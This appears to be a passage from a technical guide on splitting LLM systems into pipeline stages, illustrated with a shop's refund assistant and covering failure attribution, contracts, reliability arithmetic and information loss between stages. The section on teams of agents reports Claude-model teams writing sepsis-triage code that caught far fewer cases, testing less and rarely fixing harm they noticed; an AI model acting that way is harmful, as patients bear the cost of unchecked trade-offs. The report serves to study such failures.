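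The study compared three ways of using GPT-4o as the judge. It could read the whole log at once, read one step at a time and stop at the first mistake, or repeatedly choose which half of the log contained the mistake. These are the average results for the two kinds of system, with and without access to the right answer to the task:

| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
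| One step at a time | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Repeated halving | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |

The study's summary reports best results of 53.5% and 14.2%, but no single method achieved both. Even the best method for naming the step was barely better than guessing, and all three methods had close to zero accuracy on this task in logs of 93 to 130 steps.

The judges' verdicts were more useful in aggregate. On Magentic-One, all three methods correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures. A team could count the verdicts against each agent to decide which one to examine first, even though individual verdicts are unreliable.

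### Results from 2026

Later work has improved on these figures. Chen and colleagues gave the investigator complete records of 220 failures, and in one version let it rerun the system to check suspected causes. In *ASCon*, Jiang, Ran and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on labelled failures to assess each step together with the steps around it and the behaviour of the agent that took it.

*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to trace information backwards from the final wrong answer and look for loops in which agents repeated themselves. This produced up to four possible causes, and the model then judged whether correcting each one would have prevented the failure. Nothing was rerun, so these judgements are untested predictions. In October, *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution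 in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) included newer models that received only the log and a question.

| Method | Failures | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, full records | TraceElephant | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Chen and colleagues, full records and reruns | TraceElephant | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| Jiang and colleagues' model | TracerTraj, similar to its training data | 81.0% | 63.3% |
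| Jiang and colleagues' model | Who&When | 45.7% | 20.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro with that model's predictions | Who&When | 67.4% | 43.5% |
| Liao and colleagues | Who&When, hand-built system | 74.1% | 32.8% |
| Liao and colleagues | Who&When, generated systems | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, asked directly | Who&When, hand-built system | 78.6% | 39.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, asked directly | Who&When, generated systems | 65.1% | 52.4% |

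On systems unlike those they were trained on, the best methods identify the exact step that caused a failure about 40% to 52% of the time. This is accurate enough to suggest where to start looking, but not to decide what to change. The accuracy of Jiang and colleagues' model fell from 63.3% to 20.1% on a benchmark it hadn't trained on. Its hints still nearly doubled DeepSeek's accuracy from 22.3%.

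The newer models did slightly better with a plain question than GPT-4o did with Liao and colleagues' elaborate procedure. But Zheng and colleagues' percentages imply test sets of only about 28 and 63 logs, so one log in the smaller set changes the score by 3.6 percentage points. These sets are too small to show which approach is better.

Reruns added only three points to Chen and colleagues' result. According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, the reruns changed the input at a suspected step and then observed only three more steps, which may often be too few to see whether the task succeeds. A replay of a five-stage pipeline can easily run to the end.

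Zheng and colleagues also examined the internal activity of smaller models. Qwen 2.5 7B identified the faulty step in the generated systems' logs at most 14% of the time, but a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity identified it 48% of the time. Qwen's own accuracy rose to 30% when the researchers strengthened the connection between the parts of the model that seemed to locate the error and those that produced the answer. They conclude that models contain more information about failures than appears in their answers. However, the classifier may also have learned where in a log mistakes usually occur, which would raise its accuracy even without information about the specific failure.

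In these benchmarks, a step's position can help reveal the error. On one part of Who&When, always blaming the last step did better than the original study's best result, according to *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026). A larger successor, Who&When Pro, was meant to have more reliable labels. According to *ReCast* (2026), each of the benchmark's 12,326 failures was made by inserting one error into a successful run, and only runs that then failed were kept. But inserted errors can also leave traces in the log. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that in runs of one text-game agent, the log contained no reasoning after the inserted error, so choosing the last step with any reasoning found the error 99.7% of the time.

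Many real failures may not have a single cause. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* reports that replay could verify a decisive step in only 11.1% of failures on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. In another collection of 143 logs, 81.1% contained more than one labelled error, with an average of four per log.

### How many failures arise between agents

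*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known breakdown of these failures, a taxonomy called MAST. It sorts them into 14 kinds under three headings: specification and system design, misalignment between agents, and checking of the result. Dividing a task would create much of the work of debugging it if most failures came from poor communication between agents, but misalignment accounts for 32.3% of the observed failures and system design for 44.2%, according to Buteau's *multi agent systems fail like organizations*.

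The 32.3% overstates the share that arises between agents. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) lists five kinds of misalignment:

| Kind of failure | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Drifting away from the task | 7.4% |
| Not asking for clarification | 6.8% |
| Restarting the conversation | 2.2% |
| Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% |
| Withholding information | 0.8% |

These add up to 19.1%, so the other 13 percentage points must belong to the sixth kind, which *LumiMAS* (2025) describes as a mismatch between an agent's reasoning and its behaviour. Both this mismatch and drifting away from the task can happen within one agent. Only the last two kinds in the table, which total 2.7%, clearly concern the information one agent sends to another or how an agent uses the information it receives.

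These labels also come from reading logs, not from replaying runs. Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out that the MAST study often found checking failures in successful runs too, so a label is evidence that something went wrong, but not that it caused the failure. The shares are for free-form systems, not fixed pipelines. A fixed pipeline can't restart a conversation between its stages, but it can lose information at an interface, and its stages usually can't ask each other for clarification.

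### A fixed pipeline with an answer at every stage

*Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Barrak, 2025) studies a design much closer to the refund assistant. A planner proposes an answer, an executor solves the task after being given the planner's answer, and a critic reviews the result. The tasks are 673 multiple-choice questions about code, logic and general reasoning. Each stage outputs one letter, so a program can check every intermediate result.

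A stage repairs an answer if it receives a wrong one and returns the right one, and harms it if it does the opposite. When the final answer is wrong, a simple rule assigns the blame:

- If the executor was right and the critic changed the answer, blame the critic.
- Otherwise, if the planner was right and the executor changed the answer, blame the executor.
- Otherwise, blame the planner.

Barrak tried eight arrangements of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as planner, executor and critic. As executor, Claude repaired answers in 10.0% of cases and harmed them in 0.25%. As critic, it repaired only 3.0% and harmed 1.9%, so a reviewing stage can introduce errors. Gemini repaired 1.3% as executor, but it had fewer mistakes to repair because it never followed GPT-4o, which made the most mistakes as planner.

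Barrak concludes that most lasting errors begin with the planner. The blame rule makes this conclusion likely, because a question that all three stages get wrong always counts against the planner, even if it was too hard for any of them. Without replay, the rule also can't show whether a better plan would have led the later stages to the right answer. The refund team could use the same measures where it has reference labels, but it would need replay to find out which corrections help.

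The pipelines did little to improve on the best single model:

| Questions | Gemini alone | Best pipeline with structured handovers | Extra right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| General reasoning (263) | 92.4% | 93.5% | 3 |
| Code (127) | 99.2% | 99.2% | 0 |
| Logic (283) | 84.5% | 85.2% | 2 |

Differences this small could easily be due to chance. The paper gives the accuracy of another logic pipeline as 82.3% in one place and 85.5% in another. The pipelines with structured handovers also cost about two to three times as much as simple single-model runs.

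Weaker models seemed to gain much more. Claude alone answered 53.5% of the code questions correctly, while a pipeline with Claude in all three roles and a structured handover between stages reached 97.6%. But recording the intermediate answers revealed that Claude was already right 96.1% of the time as planner, before any other stage had acted. Most of the gain must therefore have come from the first stage, perhaps from its prompt or answer format, and a single model might have benefited just as much.

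### When fixing one stage makes the result worse

Knowing which stage caused one failure doesn't tell a team which stage to improve. *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) examined this problem before LLM pipelines existed, using a system that captioned photographs in three fixed stages. A detector listed words for what it detected in the photograph, a language model turned the words into 500 possible captions without access to the photograph, and a ranker chose the best one.

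Nushi and colleagues paid people online to correct the output of each stage of an image-captioning pipeline for 1,000 images. They put the corrections back into the pipeline, ran the later stages, and asked other people to judge the new captions. This simulates a better component without anyone building it. The original system produced a satisfactory caption for 57.8% of the images. Correcting the detector's output brought an improvement of 18%, compared with 3% for the language model and 27% for the ranker. The system's designers had expected the detector to matter more than the ranker.

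In the experiment, correcting a mistake also made some captions worse. In one case, the detector's mistake had hidden a weakness in the next stage, the language model. The detector had wrongly listed a computer in a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses. When people removed that word, the language model assigned a low probability to a bear with glasses and wrote about a person instead.

In another picture, the caption mentioned a blender that wasn't there. The detector had given "blender" a low score, the language model had used the word in an implausible sentence, and the ranker had chosen that sentence anyway. Each stage contributed to the error, and none was clearly the cause. Nushi and colleagues therefore recommend testing corrections in combination as well as one at a time, because when two stages are entangled, the result may improve only if both are fixed.

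The refund team could do the same with 100 failed requests. If correcting the labels alone rescues 45 of them, correcting the retrieved policies alone rescues 15, and correcting both rescues 75, then at least 15 requests needed both corrections. A team that tested each stage separately would underestimate the value of fixing the two together. The numbers of rescued requests are upper limits, because a real improvement to the classify stage won't get every label right.

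A team without reference outputs can start by counting the kinds of mistakes in its logs. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites practitioners' advice to read at least 100 logs, note the first thing that went wrong in each, group the notes into five to ten themes and begin with the most common. It also recommends keeping people involved in deciding what caused a failure, because automated judges did poorly on Who&When. The team can then replay a few cases from the largest group to check whether the suspected mistake causes the failures. Before releasing the fix, the team should also replay some requests that already succeed, in case the old mistake was hiding another one.

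## Getting from tested stages to a tested system

Suppose every stage of the refund pipeline passes its own tests. The team would like to conclude that the whole assistant works, because stage tests are cheaper than end-to-end tests and their failures are easier to trace. The conclusion follows only if:

- each stage's tests use the kinds of input it receives in practice, in roughly the same proportions
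- the final result is right whenever every stage meets its specification
- the stages affect each other only through the outputs they pass on, and not through hidden shared state, such as a common memory or cache

No specification required Gemini CLI's summary to keep users' saved preferences, so they were lost even though each part followed its own instructions. Kaiser and Perry (1988), in *INFUSE Test Management*, give an example of a failure caused by shared state. One routine blanks the screen and another draws a picture in the background. Each works when tested alone, but a program that draws the picture and then blanks the screen loses the picture. In the refund pipeline, the retrieve stage might cache the returns policy. If every test starts with an empty cache, no test will reveal that customers get the old policy for an hour after each change.

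### A guarantee for the refund limit

Assume-guarantee reasoning is a way to prove something about a whole system by checking its parts separately. For each part, an engineer states what the part may assume about its surroundings and what it guarantees in return. Software engineers call this pair a contract. Blundell, Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu, in *Assume-Guarantee Testing*, give the simplest rule for combining two parts, *M₁* and *M₂*:

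⟨*A*⟩ *M₁* ⟨*P*⟩

⟨true⟩ *M₂* ⟨*A*⟩

therefore ⟨true⟩ *M₁* ‖ *M₂* ⟨*P*⟩

The first line means that *M₁* ensures the property *P* as long as the assumption *A* holds. The second means that *M₂* ensures *A* without assuming anything. It follows that the two together ensure *P*.

For the refund assistant, *P* is "no refund above $200 without a person's approval", *M₁* is the limit check, and *M₂* is the rest of the system. *A* is the assumption that every refund passes through the check and that the payment system pays exactly the amount the check approved. If *A* holds, the check can ensure *P* even if the decide stage approves $5,000. An engineer can establish *A* by confirming that only the limit check has the password for the payment system. The same guarantee applies to a single prompt with the check behind it.

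The guarantee holds only if its assumption is true, and it covers only what its wording specifies. If a separate tool issues vouchers without going through the check, *A* is false. If the model refunds $150 twice on one order, *P* holds as written, but the shop has paid $300 without approval.

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) presents a tool that can express limits of this second kind. Its contracts use only conditions that code can check, such as which tool the agent called, the value of a field, or a running total for the session. One example contract assumes that a policy service supplies valid authorization, and guarantees that the agent issues refunds only within the authorized limit. The tool distinguishes a failed assumption from a broken guarantee, so the team can tell whether to look at the policy service or the agent. A session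 total would catch two refunds in one chat, but it would miss a second refund in a new chat the next day unless the contract also checks the order's refund history.

Combining many such guarantees takes more work. In *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), engineers must check the required conditions again each time they join another module. If a payment provider later changes its access policy, the team can use the record of those conditions to trace which guarantees depended on the old policy.

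Blundell and colleagues adapted the rule from proofs to tests. They run each component alone and check the recorded runs against *A* and *P*. In their example, a channel must receive a message before it sends one. Checking one run of each component covered four possible runs of the assembled system and revealed a fault that two of those four runs would not have shown. They also tried the method on the controller of a NASA rover and found a component that differed from its design, although the system still met the property being checked.

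Such tests cover only the runs that took place, and they combine into a run of the pipeline only when the output in one stage's test matches the input in the next stage's test. For example, a test in which the classify stage outputs "late" can't be combined with a test in which the decide stage receives "damaged". With an LLM, the same input might also produce a different run next time.

### Treating the customer fairly

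The shop also wants the assistant to treat customers fairly, and the argument fails for this requirement. Suppose a customer asks on day 44 to return an unwanted kettle, and the shop takes three days to ask for the order number. When the request reaches the decide stage, the order is 47 days old. The classify stage returns the right label, the retrieve stage fetches the right policy, the decide stage correctly applies the 45-day rule and refuses the return, and the reply is polite. Every stage has met its specification, but most people would call the refusal unfair.

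The team can fix this case by counting the days up to the customer's first message, a rule that code can check. But nobody can show that a list of such rules guarantees fairness, so the team can't derive "fair" from the guarantees of the separate stages. Fairness also involves comparing customers. If a polite message gets a refund and an angry one about an identical order doesn't, neither conversation looks wrong by itself. The team can test for this by sending both messages through the whole pipeline, but it still needs people to read complete conversations.

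### Weyuker's two axioms

In 1986 Elaine Weyuker published a set of axioms about when a program has been tested enough. *Adequate Testing of Component-Based Software* (Rosenblum, 1997) quotes the two that concern components. In both, tests are "adequate" if they meet a chosen standard of coverage, such as taking every path through the code at least once.

The antidecomposition axiom holds that tests can be adequate for a whole program but not for a component inside it. Suppose the shop's website accepts returns only of complete orders. An end-to-end suite could cover everything the assistant does there without testing how the decide stage handles a refund for one item out of three. If another team reuses that stage for telephone orders, where customers often return single items, the stage needs new tests. Kaiser and Perry reached a similar conclusion about object-oriented programs, in which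 one piece of code can inherit routines from another. They found that tested routines need new tests in most new contexts, although they had expected that programmers could reuse them without retesting.

The anticomposition axiom is the reverse: tests can be adequate for each of two components without being adequate for the combination. Suppose the shop moves orders to an archive a month after purchase, and the 45 days run from delivery. Two tests take both routes through the retrieve stage and both routes through the decide stage:

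| | Delivered within 45 days | Delivered over 45 days ago |
|---|---|---|
| **Main database** | Test 1: delivered 10 days ago, approve | Cannot occur |
| **Archive** | Not tested | Test 2: delivered 200 days ago, refuse |

Suppose the archive keeps the purchase date but not the delivery date. Test 2 still passes, because 200 days is too late by either date. But if a customer bought a kettle 50 days ago and received it 40 days ago, the pipeline wrongly refuses the return. If one stage has *p* paths and the next has *q*, the two together can have up to *p* × *q* paths. Kaiser and Perry conclude that integration tests, which run components together, are always necessary.

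Rosenblum accepts both axioms but considers them of limited use. They show only that such programs exist, so they describe the worst case but not how often it occurs. They also assume that testers achieve full coverage, which is rare. Rosenblum proposes judging a component's tests by the inputs that the surrounding program sends it. If a tester covers a decide-stage rule with the request type "changed mind about a gift", but the classify stage has no such label, the test adds to the stage's coverage without helping this system. A suite can also skip a rule that the shop's requests never reach and still be adequate for the shop.

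### How the mix of inputs changes reliability

The same idea applies to success rates. A component's reliability is the probability that it handles an input correctly, and this depends on which inputs it gets. Hamlet, Mason and Woit, in *Theory of System Reliability Based on Components*, divide the inputs into groups and measure a failure rate *f* for each. If *h* is the share of inputs in each group, the reliability is:

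*R* = *h₁*(1 − *f₁*) + *h₂*(1 − *f₂*) + … + *hₙ*(1 − *fₙ*)

This is why the refund pipeline's decide stage became less accurate when more requests arrived labelled "changed mind", even though its prompt hadn't changed.

In a pipeline, each stage determines the mix that the next one receives. Hamlet and colleagues illustrate this with two numerical components, the second of which takes the first one's output:

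| Input to the second component | Failure rate | Share in an even mix | Share sent by the first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or less | 10% | 25% | 0% |
| 1 to 10 | 0% | 25% | 10.2% |
| 11 to 100 | 0% | 25% | 14.1% |
| Over 100 | 2% | 25% | 75.7% |
| **Reliability** | | **97.0%** | **98.5%** |

A developer who tested the second component on an even mix would report 97.0%, but in this system it achieves 98.5%. Behind a component that sent only negative numbers, it would achieve 90%. (The paper gives the first component's reliability as 0.896, but the failure rates it lists make it 0.996, so the pair succeeds about 98% of the time.)

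The refund team can use this method where one stage passes the next a value from a short list. The team measures the decide stage separately for each of the five labels, counts how often the classify stage sends each one, and recalculates the overall rate whenever the mix of labels changes. The method is less reliable for free text because it treats all inputs within a group as equally likely, which isn't true of a group like "angry messages about damage". Hamlet and colleagues point out that a faulty first component can make the predicted mix wrong, so the two components are not independent.

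For ordinary code, a team can sometimes calculate an upper limit on the failure rate under a new mix of inputs. *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile* (Bishop, 2002) derives this limit from the change in how often each segment of code runs, and in some cases the limit holds for any mix. This could help with the pipeline's ordinary code, but an LLM call has no code segments that correspond to the rules in its prompt.

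### Combining four success rates

Suppose each of the four model calls succeeds on 98% of the requests that customers really send, and the limit check never fails. If failures are independent, the chance that all four calls succeed is:

0.98⁴ ≈ 92.2%

Failures may not be independent, particularly if all four calls use the same model. A long, confused message might defeat several stages at once. The possible range is easiest to see with 1,000 requests, of which each stage fails on 20:

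| How the failures overlap | Requests with at least one failure | All four stages succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Every failure is on a different request | 80 | 92.0% |
| Failures are independent | About 78 | 92.2% |
| All four stages fail on the same 20 requests | 20 | 98.0% |

Therefore, if success at every stage implies success overall, the assistant will be right at least 92% of the time, however the failures overlap. It could do better than you would expect from the table if later stages repair some mistakes or if some mistakes don't matter. By the same reasoning, each stage would have to succeed 99.5% of the time to guarantee 98% overall.

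Uncertainty about each stage's failure rate also adds up, so end-to-end tests give a tighter estimate of how the whole system performs. If a stage passes all of 200 tests on typical requests, its failure rate could still be as high as 1.5%, at 95% confidence. With four such stages, the pipeline could fail on almost 6% of requests. If the pipeline instead passed all of 200 end-to-end tests, the upper limit on its failure rate would be 1.5%.

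### The Decomposition Tax

The 92% minimum no longer holds if a later stage needs information that never reaches it. *The Decomposition Tax* (Bu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) measured how much accuracy pipelines lose this way, using 21 open-weight models and 200 problems from each of two mathematics benchmarks, GSM-Hard and MATH-500. It compared two versions of each pipeline, with the same model, stages and instructions. In one version, every stage after the first received only the previous stage's output. In the other, every stage also received the original problem. The decomposition tax is the difference in accuracy between the two versions.

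The largest tax in their main set of tests was for gemma-3-12B, a Google model, in a four-stage pipeline on MATH-500:

| What the model could read | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Only the previous stage's output | 15.0% |
| The previous stage's output and the original problem | 55.5% |
| The whole problem, in a single call | 79.5% |

The first stage in this pipeline lists the quantities in the problem and what the problem asks for. It can pass a test of that instruction by copying every number correctly, even if it omits that one quantity is twice another. The next stage then can't recover the relationship. This case was extreme, but the tax was clearly above zero on this pipeline for 17 of 20 models with MATH-500 and 16 of 20 with GSM-Hard.

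Bu and colleagues also ran a placebo to check whether a longer prompt had helped simply by giving the model more text to process. They replaced the problem's words with blanks, leaving at most one, and kept its layout and word count. This lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 1.0 percentage points on three models, so the extra length didn't help. They ran the placebo only on GSM-Hard, not on the benchmark with the headline result. They also didn't test whether the restricted pipeline would catch up if it could use the same number of tokens for more reasoning.

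Two repairs worked well. The first showed the original problem to the stage just after the handover that loses information. This worked better than showing it to the stage before the handover for all seven models tested, on both benchmarks. For gemma-3-12B on MATH-500, it raised accuracy by 23.5 points, while showing the problem to the earlier stage lowered accuracy by 2.5. The second repair told the listing stage to keep both the quantities and "every relationship stated between them". In a three-stage pipeline, this cut gemma-3-12B's tax from 36.5 points to 7.0.

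The repairs did not make pipelines better than single calls. Even when every stage of the four-stage pipeline had access to the problem, its solve rate averaged 12 percentage points lower than a single call's, and it did better in only 17 of 104 comparisons. Bu and colleagues also tried to predict from the prompts which stage would lose the most, but their rule failed when they tested it against predictions fixed in advance, so a team has to measure each stage.

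These results come from models with 1 to 24 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial models, and almost entirely from mathematics, where one missing relationship can make an answer wrong. On a simple task with no mathematics, the tax was smaller in all four comparisons across two models. Bu and colleagues also cite a 2023 experiment by Radhakrishnan and colleagues, in which a Claude model's average accuracy on four sets of questions fell from 85.6% to 81.8% when it answered each subquestion in a separate context. A typical pipeline probably loses closer to a few percentage points than 40.

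The refund pipeline has the same weakness. Suppose a customer writes that one lid in a $90 set of pans arrived broken and asks for a new lid. The classify stage correctly returns "damaged", and the decide stage, which never receives the message, refunds $90. Sending the message to the decide stage would fix this but make the stage harder to test, because its decision could then depend on any wording in the message as well as on the five labels. A compromise is to add fields for the missing details, such as which items broke and what the customer wants, as Bu and colleagues did when they prompted the listing stage to keep the relationships.

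### When a better stage makes the system worse

*Fixes That Fail* defines a self-defeating improvement as one that makes a model better at its own task but makes a later model worse, even after engineers retrain the later model to use the new output. The main example comes from software for self-driving cars. One model estimates distances from a pair of camera images, and two others use the estimates to detect cars and pedestrians. The researchers trained the distance model in a new way that reduced its average error from 1.28 to 1.21. They then retrained two types of detector and measured their precision on a scale from 0 to 100:

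| Detector | With the old distance model | With the improved one |
|---|---|---|
| Cars, first type | 39.9 | 38.8 |
| Cars, second type | 33.6 | 32.8 |
| Pedestrians, first type | 34.4 | 27.6 |
| Pedestrians, second type | 43.0 | 43.1 |

The new distance model was more accurate within 20 metres but less accurate beyond that, which hurt the results on cars because most of them were far away. This does not explain the loss on pedestrians, because the test included only those within 20 metres. That loss arose because the detectors had also trained on distant pedestrians, whose images were now noisier. When the researchers trained the detectors only on nearby pedestrians, the new distance model improved both types of detector, by 3.7 and 2.0 points.

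The refund team could make a similar mistake if it judged the classify stage only by the share of correct labels. Suppose "late" and "missing" parcels both lead to a refund, so confusing them does no harm. Here are invented results for 1,000 requests:

| | Old classify prompt | New classify prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels that don't affect the decision | 40 | 5 |
| Wrong labels that lead to a wrong decision | 10 | 25 |
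| Correct labels | 95% | 97% |

The new prompt passes more stage tests but makes more than twice as many wrong decisions. Weighting each error by its effect on the customer would reveal this problem. Weighting wouldn't help if a later stage had come to depend on an earlier stage's mistakes, as in Nushi and colleagues' captioning system. The team therefore also has to rerun the end-to-end tests after an apparent improvement.

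### Teams of agents that overlook safety

Some requirements go unmet because no part of the system is responsible for them. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) compared single agents with teams of agents running on the same model. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions required the program to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Doing both was impossible on the data provided, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. Each team had eight coders and a project manager, which divided the work into eight modules.

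With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the teams' programs caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, agents built a news recommender that had to balance views against misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other four models. A team's behaviour on one task was therefore a poor predictor of its behaviour on another, even with the same model.

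In the logs, the sepsis teams tested the complete program less often than single agents did, noticed harm less often and were less likely to fix it when they did. These differences may explain the safety gap on that task, since they statistically accounted for 84% of it. They accounted for less of the gap on the news task, where the link between these behaviours and safety was consistent only for Opus 4.7. A Claude model labelled the behaviour in the logs and could see how each run had turned out. This may have influenced its labels, although it had to support each one with a quotation.

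Having agents review each other's modules didn't reliably close the gap, even when the reviewers had instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. The most reliable remedy combined a document setting out the system's safety requirements with a lead agent that was responsible for the complete program and could change any file.

All the models were Claude models, and the two goals conflicted by design, so the gaps may be smaller in ordinary work. The agents also had more freedom than the refund pipeline's stages, which can't decide to test the whole system. But Srinivasan and colleagues' explanation could apply to the people who build a pipeline. If a different team owns each stage, someone still has to be responsible for requirements such as fair treatment and have the authority to change any stage that prevents the system from meeting them.

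### Integration tests for the refund pipeline

The team needs tests for the faults that can survive when every stage passes its own suite:

| Test | What to do | Example of a fault it could find |
|---|---|---|
| Real handovers | Give each stage saved outputs from the stage before it, in the proportions seen in use | The decide stage struggles with a common kind of order record that nobody wrote a test for |
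| Combined paths | Pair each route through one stage with each possible route through the next | The pipeline refuses an archived order delivered 40 days ago |
| Lost information | Run each later stage with and without the customer's message | The decide stage refunds a whole set of pans for one broken lid |
| Ways around the code | Try every tool and account that can pay a customer, and try repeated payments | A voucher avoids the limit check |
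| Shared state | Send requests in different orders, at the same time, and just after a policy change | The retrieve stage uses yesterday's policy |
| Complete conversations | Have people, or a judge checked against people, assess the whole exchange | The shop's own delay makes a customer miss the deadline |

Real handovers are the easiest to start with, because the team can reuse the logs it keeps for tracing failed runs. The logged outputs come from the current version of each stage, so the team has to collect new ones after changing a prompt.

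The team can test for lost information with a simple version of Bu and colleagues' experiment, by giving the customer's message to one stage at a time and counting how many more final decisions are right. If the decide stage improves from 90% to 96%, the interface before it is losing information that affects the decision. The team can also run the same requests through a single call to measure how much accuracy the pipeline loses overall.

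For the complete conversations, the team should draw a random sample of real requests so that the pass rate reflects what customers experience. Rare but serious cases, such as a $900 refund or a customer who threatens legal action, will seldom appear in that sample, so the team should test them separately and leave those results out of the pass rate.

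## Choosing where each behaviour should be specified

For each of its 40 rules, the refund team can choose whether to put it in ordinary code, in a separate stage with its own prompt, or in a prompt shared with many other rules.

### Five questions for each requirement

1. Can anyone state it exactly? If so, put it in code. If only part of it is exact, put that part in code.
2. Can people label the intermediate result? If they agree on the right label, a separate stage can have its own tests.
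3. How much context does it need? A rule that depends on the whole conversation belongs in a prompt that includes the whole conversation.
4. How costly is a miss? If one failure could do serious harm, add a second check, wherever the rule itself goes.
5. How often does it change? Put a rule that changes often where an edit affects the fewest other tests.

The first question matters most for rules about numbers and dates. Huyut (2026), in *The Harness Is the Model*, tested four open-weight models as assistants for a simulated bank, in 3,120 conversations. The five set-ups differed in what surrounded the model, such as whether code looked up the customer's records in advance. In every set-up except one where the models had to search for the relevant parts of the bank's manual, they handled at least 93% of cases correctly in seven of the 11 groups of rules. But they handled only 67% to 71% of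 cases correctly when a customer wanted to withdraw from a loan, which the manual allowed for 14 days. No set-up fixed this, and Huyut recommends code for date windows and cumulative limits. The models were of moderate size and ran with reasoning turned off, so stronger ones would probably do better, but code can subtract dates reliably.

Code can also enforce rules that don't involve arithmetic. *interwhen* (2026) describes a system in which a model turns written policies, such as a shop's rule that refunds for cancelled orders go only to the original payment source, into code that checks whether they are followed. A person still has to confirm that the specification matches the policy, and a guideline such as "prioritize customer satisfaction" is much harder to convert. OpenAI advises developers using GPT-5.5 to define output formats with its Structured Outputs feature rather than in the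 prompt where possible.

Many rules are only partly exact. *SCOPE* (2026) splits a written rule into questions that a model answers and code that combines the answers. The refund team could use a model to determine whether the customer has changed their mind and code to count the days.

Code can also work out which instructions apply before the model receives them. *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* (2026) tested different ways of wording the instruction files that coding agents read. Claude Opus 5 followed direct instructions 78.0% and conditional ones 64.2% of the time. The refund team could remove the condition "if the item was on sale" from the prompt and have code add the instruction only for sale items.

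The second question rules out some stages that seem sensible in a design. *ADOPT* (2025) notes that labels for individual model calls are hard to obtain, and that developers often have only the correct final result. People can usually agree on whether a message reports damage, but they would find it harder to agree on how upset a customer is on a scale of one to five, so a stage that produced this score would be difficult to test.

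Context matters because facts can get lost between stages. Li and Wang (2026), in *Governance at the Boundary*, gave the same banking tasks and policy to a single agent, a three-stage pipeline, and a coordinator with subagents. They then counted how often an important fact disappeared when it had to cross two handovers:

| Model | Single agent | Pipeline | Coordinator with subagents |
|---|---|---|---|
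| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0 of 16 | 9 of 16 | 22 of 26 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0 of 27 | 1 of 30 | 1 of 18 |

The system escalated too little when it lost a warning sign and too much when it lost a fact that cleared the customer. The counts are small, and both models were too weak for the tasks, fully succeeding in only eight of 596 runs. The program searched each handover for set terms, so it may have counted some reworded facts as lost. Still, the results fit the losses that Bu and colleagues measured in mathematics pipelines.

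A second model call may help catch serious mistakes that code can't. In one of Huyut's set-ups, the same model reviewed every action and message before it took effect. Violations fell from 9.6% to 6.4% of conversations, with no increase in wrongful refusals, although the system processed about 1.8 times as much input. The reviewer didn't help with the 14-day deadline, probably because it made the same mistake as the agent.

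### Placing five refund rules

| Rule | Exact? | Can people label an intermediate result? | Context needed | Cost of a miss | How often it changes | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No refund above $200 without a person's approval | Yes | Not needed | Amount | High | Rarely | Code |
| Refuse change-of-mind returns after 45 days | Partly | Yes, the request type | Message and order date | Medium | Often | Classify stage, then code |
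| A parcel both late and damaged counts as damaged | No | Yes, the request type | Message | Medium | Rarely | Classify stage |
| Never promise a payment date | No | No | Whole conversation | Medium | Rarely | Shared prompt, with a reviewer if misses are common |
| Acknowledge the customer's problem sympathetically | No | No | Whole conversation | Low | Often | Shared prompt |

The 45-day rule benefits most from being split. If the shop extends the period to 60 days for Christmas, an engineer changes one number and no prompts. The assistant can still get the result wrong by misreading the message, but the classify stage's tests are designed to catch that.

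The payment-date rule is harder to place, because code can't recognise every way of promising a date. A separate stage wouldn't help much either, since the only thing to label is the finished reply. The procedure can't place the loyalty rule until the shop defines it.

### Test burden of the mixed design

Suppose the team applies the same questions to all 40 rules. The ten retrieval rules depend only on the request type and the order, so code can implement them. Nine of the 14 decision rules are also exact. The other five need judgement, so they go in a shared prompt with the eight reply rules, and that prompt also receives the customer's message. The eight classification rules stay in a separate model call.

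| | Single prompt | Original pipeline | Mixed design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts to maintain | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Rules in prompts | 40 | 40 | 21 |
| Pairs of rules in the same prompt | 780 | 192 | 106 |
| Labels for 200 test messages | 200 outcomes | 200 outcomes, 200 request types, 200 sets of records and policies | 200 outcomes, 200 request types |
| Rule tests to rerun after changing the 45-day limit | 200 | 70 | Code tests only |
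| Rule tests to rerun after editing a tone rule | 200 | 40 | 65 |
| Rule tests to rerun after replacing every model | 200 | 200 | 105 |

The last three rows assume five tests per rule and leave out end-to-end tests and tests of later stages on new inputs.

Most of the improvement over the single prompt comes from moving rules into code. If the team moved the same 19 rules into code but kept the other 21 in one prompt, that prompt would have 210 pairs of rules. Giving classification its own call reduces this to 106. The single prompt could also provide some of the same evidence, because the model would have to state the request type when it called the eligibility-checking code.

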